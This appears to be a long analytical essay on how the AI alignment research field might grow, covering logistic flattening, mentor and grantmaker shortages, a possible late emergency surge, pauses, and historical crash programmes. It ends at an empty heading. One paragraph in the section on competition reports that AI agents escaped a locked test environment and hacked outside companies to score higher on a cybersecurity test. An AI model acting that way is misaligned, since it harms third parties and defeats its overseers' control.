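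## Growth that flattens

Growth flattens when the number of researchers keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year, until it settles near a ceiling. The usual model is the logistic curve. If N is the number of researchers, L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate while the field is still tiny, then

dN/dt = kN(1 − N/L)

While N is a small fraction of L, the expression in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. When N reaches half of L, the proportional growth rate has fallen to half of k. The field gains people fastest at that point and more slowly afterwards.

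Suppose that there are 600 researchers, that their number is growing by 21 per cent a year, and that the ceiling is 2,000. The field is already at 30 per cent of its ceiling, which has slowed it somewhat, so k = 0.19 / 0.7 = 0.27, equivalent to 31 per cent a year. After t years the number of researchers is

N(t) = 2,000 / (1 + 2.33 exp(−0.27t))

This gives about 1,250 researchers after five years and 1,730 after ten, compared with 1,560 and 4,040 if growth continued at 21 per cent.

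Flattening is different from a temporary dip, after which growth resumes at its old rate, and from a decline, in which more people leave than join. Starting from the same 600 people, the researcher-years added are:

| Path | Next 2 years | Next 5 years | Next 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at 21% a year | 1,460 | 5,000 | 18,000 |
| Growth flattens towards 2,000 people | 1,440 | 4,600 | 12,200 |
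| Growth stops for one year, then resumes at 21% | 1,260 | 4,200 | 15,000 |
| Staff fall by 10% a year | 1,080 | 2,300 | 3,700 |

Over five years, a one-year pause reduces the work done by more than the ceiling does, because the pause takes effect at once. The ceiling reduces the work by 1 per cent after two years, 8 per cent after five and a third after ten. Even a ceiling of 1,000 people would leave 4,050 researcher-years over the next five years, about a fifth less than continued growth. Someone who expects transformative AI within five years can therefore treat flattening as a minor question.

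Whether growth flattens makes a major difference for someone who expects AGI in 2050, the experts' median year. Growth of 21 per cent a year from 2025 to 2050 would require about 70,000 researchers by 2050 and would add 366,000 researcher-years. A field that levelled off at 2,000 people would add 41,000.

### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

The first part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain that early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate and very little about the ceiling, because the ceiling has hardly affected anything yet. The counts of alignment researchers have the same problem. With a suitable k, a logistic curve with any ceiling above 600 passes exactly through McAleese's rounded counts for 2022 and 2025:

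| Ceiling | 2022 | 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 600 | 840 | 950 |
| 2,000 | 300 | 600 | 1,020 | 1,430 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 600 | 1,160 | 2,140 |
| None | 300 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,400 |

A count in 2028 could probably rule out a ceiling of 1,000. Ruling out a ceiling of 2,000 would be harder, because the gap between 1,020 and 1,200 is smaller than many of the errors readers found in McAleese's figures for single organisations. By 2031 the difference would be easy to detect.

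More data from the early years wouldn't help much. The blog post *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025) reports that a fit to points from before the midpoint may fail completely or have very wide errors, and that a few points spread along the curve are better than many at one end. Sandberg and colleagues also describe a curve that is perfectly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling. Even infinitely many exact measurements from before that point would reveal nothing about the ceiling.

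People who fit such curves anyway tend to conclude that growth is about to slow. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper that predicted COVID-19 cases would peak that October and total 14 million worldwide. When Sandberg and colleagues wrote, there had already been at least ten times that many cases. Forecasters have also wrongly predicted an imminent peak in world oil production for decades.

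The S-curve that a reader saw in McAleese's 2025 chart calls for caution. McAleese replied that organisations founded late in 2025 were still missing, which explains some of the bend, but the method explains more of it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* uses each organisation's 2025 staff count for every year since its founding, so anyone an older organisation hired in 2024 or 2025 appears in the chart as if they had been there from the start. If the field had switched from founding organisations to expanding them, the line would bend this way even while staff numbers kept growing.

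A fair test of whether growth is flattening needs each organisation's staff numbers at three or more dates, several years apart. Under exponential growth, each period adds more people than the last. The additions shrink and stay small if growth is flattening, but recover if it has only dipped.

### Whether willing people are running out

Ord expected a plateau because he thought a cause recruits the people who are easiest to reach first. If that supply were nearly used up, programmes for newcomers would struggle to fill their places, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about hiring, reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. It expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. Some fellows attend more than one programme and others will work on something other than alignment, but one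 suitable fellow in ten would be more than enough for growth of 21 per cent, which requires 126 newcomers in the first year.

Experienced people are also trying to enter the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people, with an average of 15 years' professional experience, who called this the most complicated career change they had made. The sample is too small to show how large the pool is, and it includes people from areas such as policy, law and communications as well as technology. But they had difficulty getting in, which is a different problem from a shortage of interest.

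### Mentors and grantmakers

Newcomers need supervision. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that technical organisations were limited mainly by a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Each senior person can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the mentoring falls, even if there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore wait for candidates who can work alone from the start, and often rely on recommendations from trusted colleagues, because a bad hire would use up supervision they can't spare.

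A shortage of mentors limits a field's growth rate rather than its size. If every experienced researcher trained one newcomer every four years, and the newcomers became mentors too, the field could grow by about 25 per cent a year at any size. The number of mentors at MATS has recently grown much faster than that.

The shortage could become a hard limit on growth if juniors stopped becoming seniors, and the interviews give some reason to worry about this. Senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than juniors do, because juniors often accept badly designed code that somebody later has to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. An organisation that stops hiring juniors in 2027 will have trained no new mentors of its own by 2032.

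The evidence for the shortage is reasonable but comes from few sources. The interviews give impressions but don't measure how many juniors a mentor can handle. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches the same conclusion but acknowledges that it relies heavily on MATS. It adds that research managers, who are especially hard to find, don't need to be outstanding researchers, so some could presumably come from other fields.

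Grantmakers are scarcer still. The same review cites an estimate of 30 to 60 people worldwide who make grants for AI safety. Coefficient Giving says that a lack of staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. According to estimates collected by Manifund, the shortage is worst at the OpenAI Foundation, which has three publicly named staff for an expected $250 million of giving in 2026, or about $83 million per person. Coefficient Giving has about $13 million per person, counting a share of its support staff.

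Yet this shortage hasn't stopped funding from growing. Coefficient Giving has expanded partly by making larger grants, which need less staff time per dollar. Most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Larger grants favour organisations already big enough to use them, so founders of small new groups are more likely to lose out.

Funders are also finding more people to make grant decisions. Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets about 40 part-time "speculators" approve small, fast grants from a combined budget of about $20 million. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants totaling $9.15 million by November 2026, nearly all of them that year. Because funders can add decision-makers this quickly, a shortage of them may delay growth by some months but is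 unlikely to limit it for long.

### Competition for the same people

The evaluation group METR offers salaries of up to $503,000 and still can't find enough staff, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider interview. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise the money to become many times larger but was limited by the supply of people. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", but it can't offer shares, which can be worth far more than the salary.

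When an AI company outbids a nonprofit for a researcher, the effect on alignment research depends on what the researcher does next. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's main alignment team, went to Anthropic in 2024. Sam Bowman, whose alignment group at New York University closed that year, was already working at Anthropic. Both kept working on safety. The field loses effort only when someone moves to building more capable AI, or never leaves that work. But a move from a listed nonprofit to a company can look like a loss in any count that covers companies poorly.

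Governments may soon compete for these people as well. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a bill in Massachusetts that would require outside auditors to check AI companies' compliance every year and assess the catastrophic risks of their models about every four months. Too few people have the skills to do this, and training more may take longer than many expect. If such laws pass, alignment research could level off while overall employment in AI safety kept growing, because auditors would hire some of the same people.

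### Groups that close or change direction

Three organisations on McAleese's technical list closed or stopped technical work in 2024: Bowman's group, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which now appears on the non-technical list as an advocacy group. Together they account for 25 people, about 5 per cent of the technical staff that the list implies for 2023.

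Teams inside companies can disappear too. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which Leike co-led, in May 2024. By February 2026 the company had also closed a second alignment team and reassigned its seven members, according to Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026), a blog post critical of the companies.

A group can close without its researchers leaving the field. Timaeus, an interpretability group with eight people on the 2025 list, merged with Resolution, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). The next list should therefore have one fewer organisation, even if all eight people are still doing the same research.

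If the number of newcomers stays fixed, departures can limit the size of the field. Suppose that 200 people joined and a tenth of all researchers left each year. A field of 600 would gain 140 people in the first year, but growth would level off at 2,000, where 200 people would leave each year. So far the intake has been growing, and 5 per cent looks high for a typical year's closures, since the list shows none in other years. But these figures exclude individual resignations, which could easily matter more.

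### Whether staff growth has followed the money

The rise in funding in 2026 makes it unlikely, for now, that growth will flatten for lack of money. It is weaker evidence against a shortage of people. Funding seems to be growing faster than staff, pay seems to be rising, and well-funded organisations seem to be having trouble filling senior posts, as we would expect if the field had plenty of money but too few suitable recruits.

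Nobody has published a count of technical staff for 2026 that could show whether growth has flattened, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports finding no reliable headcount. Figures for individual organisations are mixed. METR had 31 technical staff in September 2025 by McAleese's estimate and 35 staff of all kinds in August 2026, so it grew by at most 13 per cent, although money was available for much more growth. BlueDot grew from 6 people to 20 in six months, but it trains newcomers and makes grants. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, mainly for benchmarks, data and economics.

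In alignment research, the largest increases are still mostly plans. Redwood Research had about ten technical staff in 2025 and now has more than $35 million a year to spend, or about $3.5 million for each of them. Even if it raises salaries and buys a lot of computing, Redwood presumably intends to hire many more people. Whether Redwood and Resolution can hire that many in 2027 without taking people from other alignment groups will be better evidence about a ceiling on growth than another rise in funding.

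## A late emergency surge

A late surge is a sudden, large rise in the effort rate shortly before transformative AI, because people see it coming. It could follow steady growth or a long plateau. A field that had levelled off at 2,000 people might double within a year if engineers elsewhere decided that alignment had become urgent. If a tenth of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees switched to alignment research, the field would gain about 530 people, nearly as many as the 604 technical staff that McAleese counted in 2025.

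The argument for expecting a useful surge has four premises:

1. The people who control money and staff will recognise that transformative AI is near.
2. Enough time will remain for them to act.
3. The extra people and money will go to alignment rather than to building more capable AI.
4. The work will be useful in the time left.

If each of the four premises had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of a useful surge would be only 24 per cent. Even at 90 per cent each, it would be 66 per cent. The first two premises also tend to conflict, because the most convincing evidence that transformative AI is near will probably come when there is least time to use it.

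### The dispute over a fire alarm

Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event short of AGI itself would bring general agreement that AGI was close. The essay starts with a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, who had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing about it. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but those with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 per cent.

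Yudkowsky thinks people hold back more because they fear looking foolish than because they doubt there is a fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it makes people leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Advances in AI are like the smoke. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people learned partly that AI had improved and partly that chess was easier than they had thought.

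Experts may not see a breakthrough coming either. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and he oversaw the first one three years later. These cases are hand-picked, and Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when it was true, but the two situations felt the same to the people in them.

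One reader of the essay compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the right forecast is that it will take another 20 rolls. Even perfect forecasters will give no warning if AGI depends on one unpredictable insight, but if it depends on many smaller improvements, the forecast time to AGI should shorten as those improvements accumulate.

Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, made nearly the opposite complaint, that people who predict disasters often assume everyone will sleepwalk into them and underestimate how hard people will work to prevent them. Examples include Marx's prediction that ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, and fears about the Y2K computer bug. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and a frightening prediction can itself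 lead people to prevent the disaster.

Readers replied with examples of disasters that people did sleepwalk into, such as the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis. One suggested checking a representative sample of past warnings, but thought one would be hard to collect. Schubert then listed five things that make sleepwalking more likely: the disaster comes too fast, people can't tell whether it will happen, it isn't vivid enough to displace more immediate concerns, conflict or free-riding gets in the way, or the problem is harder than it looked. Schubert named AGI as a possible case of the second. All five could turn out to apply to AGI, so a general tendency to avert disasters is only mildly reassuring here.

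Events up to late 2026 suggest that Yudkowsky was right to expect continued disagreement but overestimated how much it would prevent action. Some forecasters expect AI to outperform people at research in 2027, while the median expert expects AGI in 2050. Yet Coefficient Giving nearly tripled its AI safety funding without waiting for them to agree. When one organisation provides more than half the money, the field is closer to the student alone in the smoky room, because that organisation can act without looking to others first. A surge too large for philanthropists to pay for would need action from governments or AI companies, which watch their rivals closely.

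### Time between the alarm and the arrival

Yudkowsky thought that people could rarely predict the timing of a breakthrough confidently more than a year or two ahead. If the warning is that short, how much a surge helps depends heavily on who joins. In the earlier example, 100 newcomers who needed a year of training added 80 researcher-years of useful work over two years, but reduced the total by 20 if only one year remained. Engineers who already train large models could help much sooner.

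Saving money for the warning period wouldn't solve this problem, because donors will probably offer plenty once the danger is obvious. Qualified people to spend it on will still be hard to find.

Staff at the leading AI companies may have more warning than everyone else, because they see new models before the public does. They would also need the least training. A surge inside the companies is therefore easier to imagine than one at universities, although the companies also have the most reason to assign the same people to capabilities work.

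Researchers disagree about whether faster AI progress lengthens or shortens the warning period. Christiano has argued that if researchers leave easy improvements unmade, people will underestimate AI for longer and then face a more abrupt change. The AI safety company Conjecture objected in a 2023 post, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, that making those improvements sooner is capabilities research and could make transformative AI arrive sooner. Both effects are probably real. Releasing an impressive model a year early may alert more people, but this helps only if their response gains more time than the early release loses.

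### Competition from capabilities research

Once people believe that transformative AI is near, being first to build it looks more valuable too. Christiano expects spending on both safety and capabilities to rise as the danger gets closer. If the alarm tripled alignment effort but halved the time left, the field would do only 1.5 times as much work before the deadline as it would have otherwise.

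Conjecture's post attributes the pull towards capabilities to venture capital, prestige, publications and excitement over new models. A commenter who had worked on alignment at Google DeepMind replied that colleagues there felt different pressures, such as discomfort about contributing to a possible catastrophe and the expectations of friends who cared about safety. These pressures may explain why alignment researchers stay in the field, but a surge would have to draw in people who don't have such friends.

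Companies also face a prisoner's dilemma, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Every company might prefer that all of them move staff from capabilities to safety, but a company that did so alone could fall behind. Still, competition doesn't always stop a company from slowing down. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

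Alarm about hacking might mostly lead to spending on computer security. That would be useful, but alignment researchers would also have to explain why the agents broke out to get a better score, and how to train agents that wouldn't. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lawmakers called recent incidents of this kind a "warning shot" and worried both about digital infrastructure and about whether researchers could reliably stop models from going rogue.

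### Why late work may be worth more

The fourth premise has better support than the first three, at least for researchers who are already trained. Ord mentions that, besides early researchers being nearsighted, people may later build tools that make the same work easier. In a comment on Conjecture's post, Christiano guessed that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to catastrophe, though he thought the average gap was smaller.

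*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives a reason to expect especially fast alignment progress once a company has a system capable of AGI but hasn't yet deployed it widely. Until then, researchers can study only AGI's predecessors, without knowing which design will matter. Afterward, they can test the actual system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress. Progress then returns to roughly its earlier rate for several years before becoming very slow. This sequence is plausible, but the durations are assumptions.

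The ten-year sketch of a level path, a growing path and a late surge can show how large the advantage of late work would have to be. The figures below assume a returns exponent of 0.5 and discount work done in the first nine years. Progress on the level path with no discount equals 100.

| Value of earlier work compared with year ten | Level path | Growing path | Late surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 100 | 88 | 59 |
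| Half | 55 | 53 | 44 |
| A third | 40 | 41 | 40 |
| A tenth | 19 | 25 | 33 |

The paths are about equal when earlier work is worth a third as much, and the surge does best when that work is worth a tenth as much. But these figures count the 900 people who join in year ten as useful from their first day. If they needed the whole year for training, the surge would score about 6 in the bottom row instead of 33.

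Ord's reasons for starting early also apply to a late surge. A surge would commit hundreds of people to whatever looked promising when it began, with little time to change course, train, recruit or do work that must be done in sequence. Ord also counted better organisations and political influence among the benefits of early work, and these continue to help for as long as they last.

Ord's essay therefore supports preparing for a surge more than waiting for one. Nearsightedness is less of a problem for money, influence and committed supporters, because people can direct them at whatever turns out to matter. Ord also wanted some early research to learn whether the risk was credible, win academic respect and keep supporters interested. A commenter on the essay added that doing research attracts people who like research, whereas talking about it attracts people who like to talk.

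When the Effective Altruism Forum promoted the essay again in January 2026, it asked readers whether the previous decade should have put more into community growth at the expense of research. One reader leaned towards agreeing, because although the decade had been a marked success, the community still seemed short of the talent and power that big problems demand. The field has grown somewhat, though, which makes a surge easier to absorb. At recent growth rates, McAleese's 604 technical staff would become roughly 800 by the end of 2026. If each newcomer takes a fifth of an experienced person's time, as assumed earlier, 800 people who spent a quarter of their time supervising could take on 1,000 newcomers. The field could then more than double in a year, but not grow ninetyfold as in the sketch.

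### Whether to plan for an early arrival

If a great deal of alignment work will happen later anyway, people working now might do best to concentrate on the possibility that there won't be a later. Cotton-Barratt compared extra work on safety for AI that arrives within 20 years with extra work for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. Under the rule that each doubling of effort is worth the same, an extra researcher-year matters more when the total is small. The ratio of the two values is then

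(p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon)

where p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is all the relevant work people will have done by the time AI arrives. With the median guesses of researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, this was 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. Direct work on the early case was about three times as valuable, even though the early case was much less likely.

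A surge mainly affects the last factor. The lowest guess for that factor, 1.4, would fit a surge that comes whenever AI does, and using it reduces the ratio to about 0.5. Someone who is sure of a surge therefore has much less reason to favour the early case. But a surge is least dependable when AI arrives early, because people may recognise the need for it too late, so a factor well above 1.4 seems more sensible.

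In Cotton-Barratt's second model, which assumes exponential growth, a boost to a smaller field matters more because it is a larger percentage increase, and relevance drops out of the calculation. The median guess was that people had already done three times as much work on the later case as on the earlier one. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later case was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier case. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models and concluded that neither case was worth orders of magnitude more than the other.

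These guesses date from 2015, when nearly everyone thought an early arrival was unlikely. The 2026 experts' median forecast is 2050, which makes the two periods roughly equally likely. With equal probabilities and the other guesses unchanged, the ratio in favour of the early case would be 15 to 1 in the first model and 3 to 1 in the second.

Embarrassment matters here, as it does in the smoke experiment. Cotton-Barratt suspected that people avoid planning for an early arrival because, even if they are right to give it a 1 per cent chance, they will look foolish 99 times out of 100. But a field that insists AI will arrive by an early date may find it harder to get attention later if AI doesn't arrive by then.

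### Signs of alarm in 2026

AI companies and their staff became more alarmed during 2026. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that in June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could slow AI development when necessary so that safety and alignment could keep pace. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He had become convinced that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable.

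In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to slow automated AI development. Mowshowitz (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) points out that they wanted the ability to slow down later and didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

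On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people described debates about this. They are a tiny share of the companies' thousands of employees, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But some of them presumably know about models that nobody outside the companies has seen.

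All this is good evidence that recognition has begun inside the companies, but weaker evidence of where people will go. Most of the public demands are for oversight, safety rules and slower development, and none of them would by itself move an engineer into alignment research. The letter has more signatories than the roughly 1,100 AI safety staff, technical and non-technical, that McAleese counted in 2025. If one in ten signatories moved to alignment from other work, the technical field would gain about 120 people, a fifth of its 2025 size.

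The 2026 rise in funding is a stronger sign, because funders have committed money and gave shorter timelines as a reason. But money takes time to become research, and no count of technical staff yet shows a jump. A surge in funding seems to have begun, and a surge in research might follow. Staff growth of 60 or 100 per cent in 2027, instead of the usual 25 to 30, would be much better evidence. Even then, the rise would count as a late surge only if transformative AI arrived soon afterwards. If it took another twenty years, the 2026 rise would look like an early spurt of growth or a false alarm.

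### Pauses as added research time

Pausing capabilities work lengthens the warning period by delaying the arrival of transformative AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation, including a limit on how quickly companies can use each new AI model to improve the next. According to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), the law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

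The extra work from a delay depends on how many researchers there are to use it:

| Delay in arrival | Researcher-years with 800 researchers | Researcher-years with 3,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 30 | 120 |
| Six weeks | 90 | 350 |
| 60 to 90 days | 130 to 200 | 490 to 740 |
| One year | 800 | 3,000 |

During one wait of 60 to 90 days, 800 researchers would add between 3 and 8 per cent to all the technical safety work done since 2010, depending on which estimate of past staff numbers is used. But the wait would recur with each new generation of models, and over four generations it would total between eight months and a year.

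The actual delay could be shorter. A company that has to wait before using its new model can keep improving the next one with human engineers and older models. And if only one company waits, a rival may reach transformative AI first, and the arrival date would hardly change. Anthropic's voluntary delays therefore help the field much less than the same delays would if a law required them of every leading company.

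The timing of a pause also matters if alignment research surges only when the deadline is visibly close, because an early pause may just postpone the surge. In the ten-year sketch, a three-month delay would add 2.5 researcher-years if it came before the alarm, when the field has ten people, and about 230 if it came afterward, when the field has 910. If research instead grows with calendar time, a three-month delay gives the field three more months at its final, largest size, whether companies pause early or late.

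Bostrom prefers late pauses because he expects a burst of progress once an AGI-capable system exists. In the multi-stage model, the best pause at that point often lasts a few months or a small number of years. In some cases it is worth reaching AGI sooner to have more time with the finished system. In a 2023 discussion, Christiano described a similar trade, in which losing a year now and getting half a year back later would break even if later years were twice as good. But he also judged that faster progress was probably already harmful on balance.

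The pauses in Bostrom's results are short partly because his model considers only people alive today, many of whom would die while waiting for the medical advances that superintelligence might bring. Someone who also gave great weight to future generations could reasonably want a much longer pause. Bostrom also models safety tests and finds that it is better to end a pause based on their results than to fix its length in advance. A fixed wait of 60 to 90 days would be too long for a system that was already safe and far too short for one that kept failing the tests.

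How much alignment researchers could achieve in a few months depends on what kind of work remains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, attributes to Amodei an "operational excellence" theory of alignment, on which AI will turn out well if everyone does their job carefully. He complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. A few more months of testing and repair could make a large difference if the theory is right, but would help very little if alignment still needs new concepts that take years to develop.

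Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could be worse than none. He also warns that the world may become more dangerous once systems close to AGI exist, for example because they make biological weapons easier to produce. That danger is a reason to keep the pause short, or at least to restrict access to the most dangerous systems while it lasts.

One advantage of a legal wait over a surge that depends on people's judgement is that it would start automatically whenever a company built a sufficiently strong model, even if nobody agreed on how close transformative AI was. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay similarly suggested that the field could choose a milestone in advance and practise responding to it, since people respond to fire alarms partly because schools train them to. But legislators would have to pass the law before a model reached the milestone, so they would need to take the danger seriously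 while the evidence was still open to dispute.

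## What past crash programmes show about late surges

Governments have several times spent heavily to solve one technical problem quickly. The best-known cases are the Apollo Moon landings, the Covid-19 vaccines and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Most of the growth rates discussed so far for alignment would multiply its staff by 1.2 to 1.5 a year. Crash programmes have grown much faster than that, although much of what they added wasn't research.

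### The Manhattan Project

President Roosevelt tentatively approved work on an atomic bomb in January 1942, and the army tested one on 16 July 1945. The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, describes a project that went from little more than talk to 125,310 employees in 22 months. A reader's comment on the post reproduces spending figures from the official history, here in millions of dollars:

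| | Aug–Dec 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 16 | 345 | 939 | 610 |
| Growth factor | – | 21 | 2.7 | 0.65 |

The factor of 21 is too high because the 1942 figure covers only five months. But monthly spending rose 34-fold between January 1943 and January 1944, from $2 million to $69 million, then climbed more slowly to a peak of $111 million in August 1944.

Most of this money went on factories to make uranium and plutonium. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists $70 million for research and development and $74 million for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, which together make up 8 per cent of the spending from 1942 to 1945. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand people at most, under 2 per cent of the project's peak staff. Both shares leave out engineers who solved hard problems while building the factories, so the true research share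 was higher, but still a small part of the project's total spending and staff.

The project found its scientists by moving people who were already trained. According to the official personnel history of the Manhattan District, the army organisation in charge, universities and companies supplied most of them under contract or released them from other work. By the time the first bomb fell on Japan, the army had also individually selected more than 3,600 scientific and technical men. Chemists and physicists were as hard to find as the much larger numbers of workers with common skills. Many scientists asked for more pay than the army thought justified, and got it because the project couldn't succeed without them.

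Construction workers were easier to replace, which mattered because about a fifth of those at the Hanford plutonium site left every month. Wellerstein estimates that the Manhattan Project had hired 485,000 people by August 1945, nearly four times its peak staff. A research field whose newcomers need months of training couldn't grow with such high turnover.

The big spending also started after the physics was fairly well understood. The US Department of Energy dates the discovery of fission to 1938–39, after about twenty years of experiments on the atomic nucleus. Physicists produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942, according to the National Park Service, and Roosevelt gave final approval for the bomb that month. More than 99 per cent of the project's spending through 1945 came after the end of 1942.

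### Apollo

President Kennedy announced the Moon landing goal on 25 May 1961, and astronauts landed eight years and two months later. Dreier, in *A new accounting for Apollo*, reconstructed the programme's spending from budget documents. Fiscal years then ended in June, so fiscal 1961 was almost over when Kennedy spoke. The figures are in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 |
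|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All spending | 299 | 881 | 2,001 | 3,173 | 3,197 | 3,334 |
| Growth factor | – | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Without construction of facilities | 246 | 629 | 1,440 | 2,535 | 2,982 | 3,305 |
| Growth factor | – | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Spending rose more than tenfold in three years and then hardly grew. Excluding launch sites and other buildings makes little difference, but the remaining figure still includes the manufacture of rockets and spacecraft, which NASA counted as research and development.

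Staff numbers rose more slowly than money. According to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, the number of contractor employees on the programme grew from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, or by a factor of 1.6 a year. NASA's own staff grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966, or by a factor of 1.24 a year, which is about as fast as the alignment field has been growing without any emergency.

The closest match for alignment research is a smaller group inside NASA that ran its first crewed flights and became the Houston centre that designed the Apollo spacecraft. *Personnel Growth*, an appendix to a NASA history, lists 354 scientists and engineers there in June 1961, 799 a year later and 1,514 in June 1963. Their number roughly doubled each year for two years, starting at a little over half the size of the technical field that McAleese counted in 2025.

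In 1962 alone the group grew from 470 scientists and engineers to 1,254, which meant 1.7 newcomers for each person there at the start of the year. The earlier estimate for alignment, in which experienced people spend a quarter of their time supervising, allowed only 1.25. NASA's recruits must have needed less help than that estimate assumes, or had more of their colleagues' time. Many had presumably worked as engineers on aircraft or missiles, and some probably managed contractors instead of doing research.

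If alignment's roughly 800 technical staff at the end of 2026 grew as fast as this group did, there would be about 3,400 two years later. They would do about 3,600 researcher-years of work in that time, compared with 2,000 if growth continued at 25 per cent a year. So even NASA's fastest growth would less than double the work done over those two years, before allowing for training and crowding.

Apollo also had a long head start. Germany had flown its first large ballistic missile in 1942, and the United States spent the 1950s building its own. NASA took over the army's rocket team in 1960, and the Saturn rocket the team was developing received $57 million that fiscal year. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* adds that NASA had considered plans for a crewed Moon landing as early as 1959, which let it answer quickly when Kennedy asked in April 1961 whether the United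 States could beat the Soviet Union there.

### The Covid-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines came much faster. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days. The US government launched Operation Warp Speed, its main vaccine programme, in May. In December, eleven months after the genome appeared, American regulators authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech.

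That design work took only days because it built on decades of research. Both vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Researchers had shown in 1990 that mRNA injected into mice could make their cells produce a chosen protein, and in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman found a way to stop it from provoking a harmful immune reaction. Others had studied coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003. By 2017 they knew how to hold the spike protein, which these viruses use to enter cells, in the shape that the immune system most needs to recognise.

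Lalani and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2023) found that the US government spent $337 million on mRNA vaccine research from 1985 to 2019. From January 2020 to March 2022, it spent about $2.3 billion on trials, manufacturing support and science, and another $29.2 billion on buying doses. Excluding the purchases, average yearly spending rose roughly a hundredfold. This comparison slightly overstates the surge, because much of the earlier money came in the last few years before the pandemic.

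Research staff grew far less than a hundredfold. Moderna grew from about 830 employees at the end of 2019 to 1,300 a year later, a factor of 1.6, and many of the new people worked on manufacturing and sales. Companies and universities mostly moved people who already worked on vaccines. With the money, they could run steps in parallel that they would normally have taken in order, such as making millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. They still couldn't run every step in parallel, because the final trials had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the disease.

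### Two emergencies that money did not end

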